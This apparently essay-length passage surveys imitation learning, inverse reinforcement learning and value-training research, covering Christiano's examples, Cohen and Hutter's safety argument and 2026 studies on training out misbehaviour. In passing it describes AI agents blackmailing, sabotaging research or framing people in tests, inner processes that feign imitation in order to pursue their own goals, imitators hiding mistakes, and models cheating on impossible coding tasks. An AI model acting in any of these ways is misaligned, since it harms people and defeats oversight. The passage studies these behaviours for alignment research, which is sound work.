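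In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The table compares three things the robot could do. Overlap is the probability that two distributions share, which equals one minus their total variation distance.

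| Robot's behavior | Overlap with the person | Chance that both do the same thing on a trial | KL(robot ‖ person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.05 | 5% | 3.0 nats |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.05 | 0.25% | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0 | 0% | Infinite |

Always failing is the closest copy of the person's behavior, although the mixed behavior is equally close when measured by overlap. The divergence is infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, because the person never stacks slowly. Ordinary cloning with log loss also favors always failing, because the robot can't match the person's fast successes and can improve its score only on the failures.

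In the red-light example, imitation misses the decisive action because it is rare. In the robot's case, the successful action is common, but the robot can't perform it, so only the rare failure is left to copy. Something similar could happen with values. Suppose an employee usually turns down improper orders with a careful argument but occasionally gives in. A system that imitates the employee but can't produce the argument could still learn to give in.

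Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the system will do only what the person would do, and that such a guarantee isn't desirable, because the best behavior for this robot is to succeed slowly, which the person never does. Christiano falls back on maximization. The system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or it could choose actions that a human rater scores highly as reproductions of the intended behavior. Christiano considers this sensible but still sees reason to try repairing direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

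A later essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, proposes such a repair, in which the person performs the task in a way the AI can copy. A second AI system tries to tell their attempts apart, and the person and the AI try to prevent this by imitating each other, though the person always completes the task. With the blocks, the person would learn to stack slowly, which would give the robot a successful attempt it could imitate.

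This works only if the person and the AI share at least one way of doing the task. As Christiano notes, if the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they have no shared way to move. The person also has to understand how the second system distinguishes them from the AI.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. If the second system learns that anyone who collects a star is human, the AI may try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise have matched the human's score. The human can fix this by not collecting stars. Christiano thinks the main problem with mimicry is that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal another way, but he doesn't expect the problem to become radically more difficult as AI improves.

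### The case that imitation is safe

Even an imperfect imitator might avoid the worst outcomes. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, while training pushes the system to be indistinguishable from a person.

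Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. One comes from David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argues that to copy human decisions well, a system probably has to learn something like human planning, and it may get the limits wrong. For example, it might miss that a person plans only a certain distance ahead or wants only a certain amount of something. Krueger is quite uncertain how much this matters and notes that small errors may be harmless.

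Cohen and Hutter reply that unlimited planning doesn't fit the data, because even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result. A system capable of a takeover should be able to tell the two apart. This argument is convincing for extreme differences but less so for a limit that the recordings seldom test, for the same reason that 999 ordinary choices don't show whether the accountant is honest.

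Another argument is that an imitator could contain a process that has its own goals and copies people during training only so that it can act on those goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process could be useful during training only by approving the prediction of what a person would do. A component that always outputs "yes" would be just as useful, so training should gradually repurpose the process's parameters for something more useful. They don't consider this conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

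They also consider an imitator continuing a story in which an AI takes over the world. The imitator would write what a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world.

The argument covers systems trained to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these systems with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. Current language models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly.

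An imitator can be used to restrain reinforcement learning by penalizing the trained system for departing from what the imitator would do. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that a learned imitator is often not confident enough to rule out an act completely, which an optimizer can exploit. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful act a probability of one in 10,000. A system that always takes the act then incurs a penalty of log(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

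### Rare harm and rare good

Close imitation protects better against rare harmful acts than against the loss of rare good ones. An imitator within total variation distance 0.01 of a person over complete runs may never do something the person does in only 1% of runs, such as reporting a costly mistake, just as the policy in the driving example never brakes for a child.

But the same distance also limits how much more often the imitator can take an action than the person does. If the person commits fraud in 0.01% of runs, the imitator can do so in at most 1.01%.

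This limit is weaker than it looks. It allows fraud to become about a hundred times as common, and a system that handles a million cases could commit about 10,000 frauds. It can also be misleading when the harm comes from an omission. Suppose the accountant finds a mistake in 1% of runs and always reports it, while the imitator finds the same mistakes and never reports them. The imitator hides a mistake in only 1% of all runs, even though it hides every mistake it finds.

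Cohen and Hutter's safety case relies on the upper limit because they are concerned with an extreme act that people don't commit. That limit gives no assurance that an imitator would refuse an improper order or speak up when something is wrong.

An imitator that asks for help can do better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that keeps several plausible models of the person. For each action a, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

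P(the imitator takes a itself) = min over plausible models m of P(a | m)

These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the learner asks the person to choose with the remaining probability. For example, if one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the accountant reporting the mistake and another assigns 0.7, the learner reports it with probability 0.7, keeps quiet with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. If one model assigns reporting a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0, the learner always asks.

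Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is unlikely when the person acts, its probability is bounded when this imitator acts, and that the imitator requests help less and less often. In a simulated travel agency, clients could quit if the restaurant recommendations didn't match their tastes. No client quit in any of the 20 trials, and the imitator requested help about 487 times on average, or in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 cases that called for a recommendation.

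The method can also preserve a rare good act. Suppose the accountant would certainly report the mistake, and the correct model is among the plausible ones. That model assigns zero probability to keeping quiet, so the imitator either reports the mistake or asks the accountant, who reports it. For this to work, someone must be available at the right moment. The proofs also assume that one of the learner's candidate models is exactly right, and nobody can expect an ordinary neural network to meet that condition.

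### Inferring values from a single choice

Inverse reinforcement learning, the first of Christiano's fallback options, infers from behavior the goals or rewards that would explain it. A common assumption is that people usually choose what they value most, but not always. If V(a) is the value of action a to the person, then

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ_b exp(V(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The learner compares hypotheses about V by how well they predict the person's choices.

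Take two hypotheses about the accountant. Under one, the accountant values honesty and reports the mistake with probability 0.95. Under the other, the accountant values reputation and reports it with probability 0.05. They make identical predictions about the other 999 choices. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (ratio for choice 1) × … × (ratio for choice 1,000)

For each of the 999 ordinary choices the ratio is 1, so they leave the odds unchanged. For the report it is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A learner that started with even odds now assigns a 95% probability to the accountant valuing honesty. If it started with odds of 1 to 19, a 5% probability, it now has even odds.

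The same evidence adds little to an average loss. A factor of 19 is log 19, or 2.9 nats, which averages only 0.003 nats per choice over 1,000 choices. One choice can therefore decide between two hypotheses that already explain the ordinary work, but, like the throttle press, it has little influence on a network still learning to do that work.

An inferred value also applies to more situations. A cloned policy might learn from the accountant's report only that this kind of invoice error should be reported. A learner that infers honesty would also expect the accountant to tell a client that a cheaper service would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a description of someone's rewards is usually much shorter than a description of their behavior and transfers better to new environments.

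Some methods described as inverse reinforcement learning are still close to copying. Christiano discusses a 2004 scheme by Abbeel and Ng that repeatedly finds a reward function separating the expert from every policy tried so far, then trains a new policy to earn that reward. The resulting policy can never outperform the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that the chosen features can measure.

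### When the rare act is a mistake

The accountant may have reported the mistake by accident, perhaps by attaching the wrong file to an email. The factor of 19 is based on the assumption that people act against their values only 5% of the time. Under stress and in an unfamiliar situation, that rate could be 40%. The report would then have a probability of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, and the factor would be only 1.5. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed error rate, and errors may be most likely in the choices that reveal most about someone's values.

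The learner could try to estimate the error rate from behavior as well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, the same complete record of the accountant's behavior fits all of these descriptions:

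- The accountant values honesty and usually acts on it.
- The accountant values concealment and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The accountant wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The accountant wants to take exactly the action they take in each situation, and is perfectly rational.

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either, because the last two descriptions are likely to be simpler than a realistic account of the person's values and biases. They need little beyond the behavior itself, and reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the concealment description, adds almost no complexity. A learner that acts on the wrong description could do very badly by the person's real values.

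Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be derived from behavior alone. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. One might be that a later apology or expression of regret indicates an error. The accountant who attached the wrong file might try to recall the email, while the honest one would probably follow up with the client.

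A pure imitator doesn't need to separate a person's values from their mistakes, but it copies both. In situations the recordings don't cover, it also has no model of what the person was trying to do.

### Demonstrators who act in order to teach

People make few revealing choices in ordinary work because they are just trying to get it done. Someone who wants to teach can choose revealing situations, for example by showing the learner an old, unnoticed mistake and then reporting it. Two such demonstrations, each favoring honesty by 19 to 1, give combined odds of 361 to 1. If one ordinary choice in a thousand is that informative, the learner would need to watch about 2,000 choices to get the same evidence.

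Two papers from 2016 support the distinction between doing a task and showing it. Mark Ho and colleagues found that people act differently when asked to teach by demonstration, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning learns better from these demonstrations. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it at first. Acting as one would alone is generally not the best way to demonstrate in this game, because an action that teaches the robot can gain more reward later than it loses now.

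Christiano's proposal to meet the AI halfway is also a form of teaching, because the person changes the demonstration to suit the learner's abilities. But people may demonstrate how they think they should behave instead of how they would behave under pressure. That may be an advantage for learning values, but it makes the demonstrations weaker evidence of what the person would do.

### Reasons added to the examples

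When the demonstrations are text, a teacher can also write down the reason for a choice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. In the test scenarios, the model is an agent with a strong goal and a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every transcript, but it explained why more often.

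| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Part of the explanation may be that good conduct sometimes leaves nothing to copy. If an assistant ignores an opportunity for blackmail and continues with its work, the transcript contains only the work. If the assistant also writes out its reasons, the decision takes up many tokens that the model has to predict, so the decisive part of the demonstration becomes less rare.

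The advice examples are the best evidence of transfer because in them the model only advises a user who faces the dilemma, whereas in the test the model has to act. In an important step in producing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Claude is meant to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

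Training on situations like those in the test transferred less well. It reduced harmful choices in the test but didn't improve behavior in a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial temptations, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not trained on such temptations.

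### Principles without demonstrations

Developers can also train a model on descriptions of the intended values, without demonstrating the behavior they want in the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmlessness.

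*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found a lasting effect. Models whose early training included positive writing about AI still behaved better than ordinary models after both received the same later training, which included many safety examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in which AI systems choose good actions, and another copy on documents in which AI systems choose bad actions. They then trained both copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

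The copy that had read about good actions did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two copies usually scored about the same, although the one trained on good actions did better in a blackmail scenario. When the models were tested as agents, neither copy's average score differed significantly from that of a model that had read neither set. The later training may explain why these results differ from Anthropic's, since the harmlessness tasks reinforced the documents and the reasoning tasks did not. But the documents were also different, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

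*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the accountant example. A language model acts as a dispatcher, assigning ships' crews to trading runs in a fictional world. It first trains on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew is also the cheapest. These examples are equally consistent with a dispatcher who cares about fairness and one who cares only about profit.

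When the researchers then offered choices between a fair crew and a cheaper one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples didn't determine which choice to make, so this difference came from the documents. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the rate at which the charter model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%.

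Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that values learned from documents are fragile. But the model also did what a good learner should, because only those 164 examples distinguished the two motives. The experiment shows that a network can learn from a small share of revealing choices when each is a separate example rather than part of a long recording. It also means that a few careless or dishonest demonstrations can undo much instruction.

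When asked in conversation, the changed model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only questioned the model about its values would have missed the change.

Rules that the later examples never showed were also harder to learn. In another test, all the training examples followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had read documents about them and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and AI companies may use better methods.

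Training a model to behave well in one area can still improve its behavior in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations about health, in which they rewarded qualities such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model scored higher on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average across all 19 was 11 percentage points higher. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

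This is evidence against the idea that a model needs stated principles to behave well in unfamiliar situations. But the researchers designed the training conversations to include conflicting interests, uncertain facts and pressure to behave badly, and they scored each answer on how well it handled them. Choices that reveal values were therefore common in the training data, whereas only one in a thousand of the accountant's records contained such a choice.
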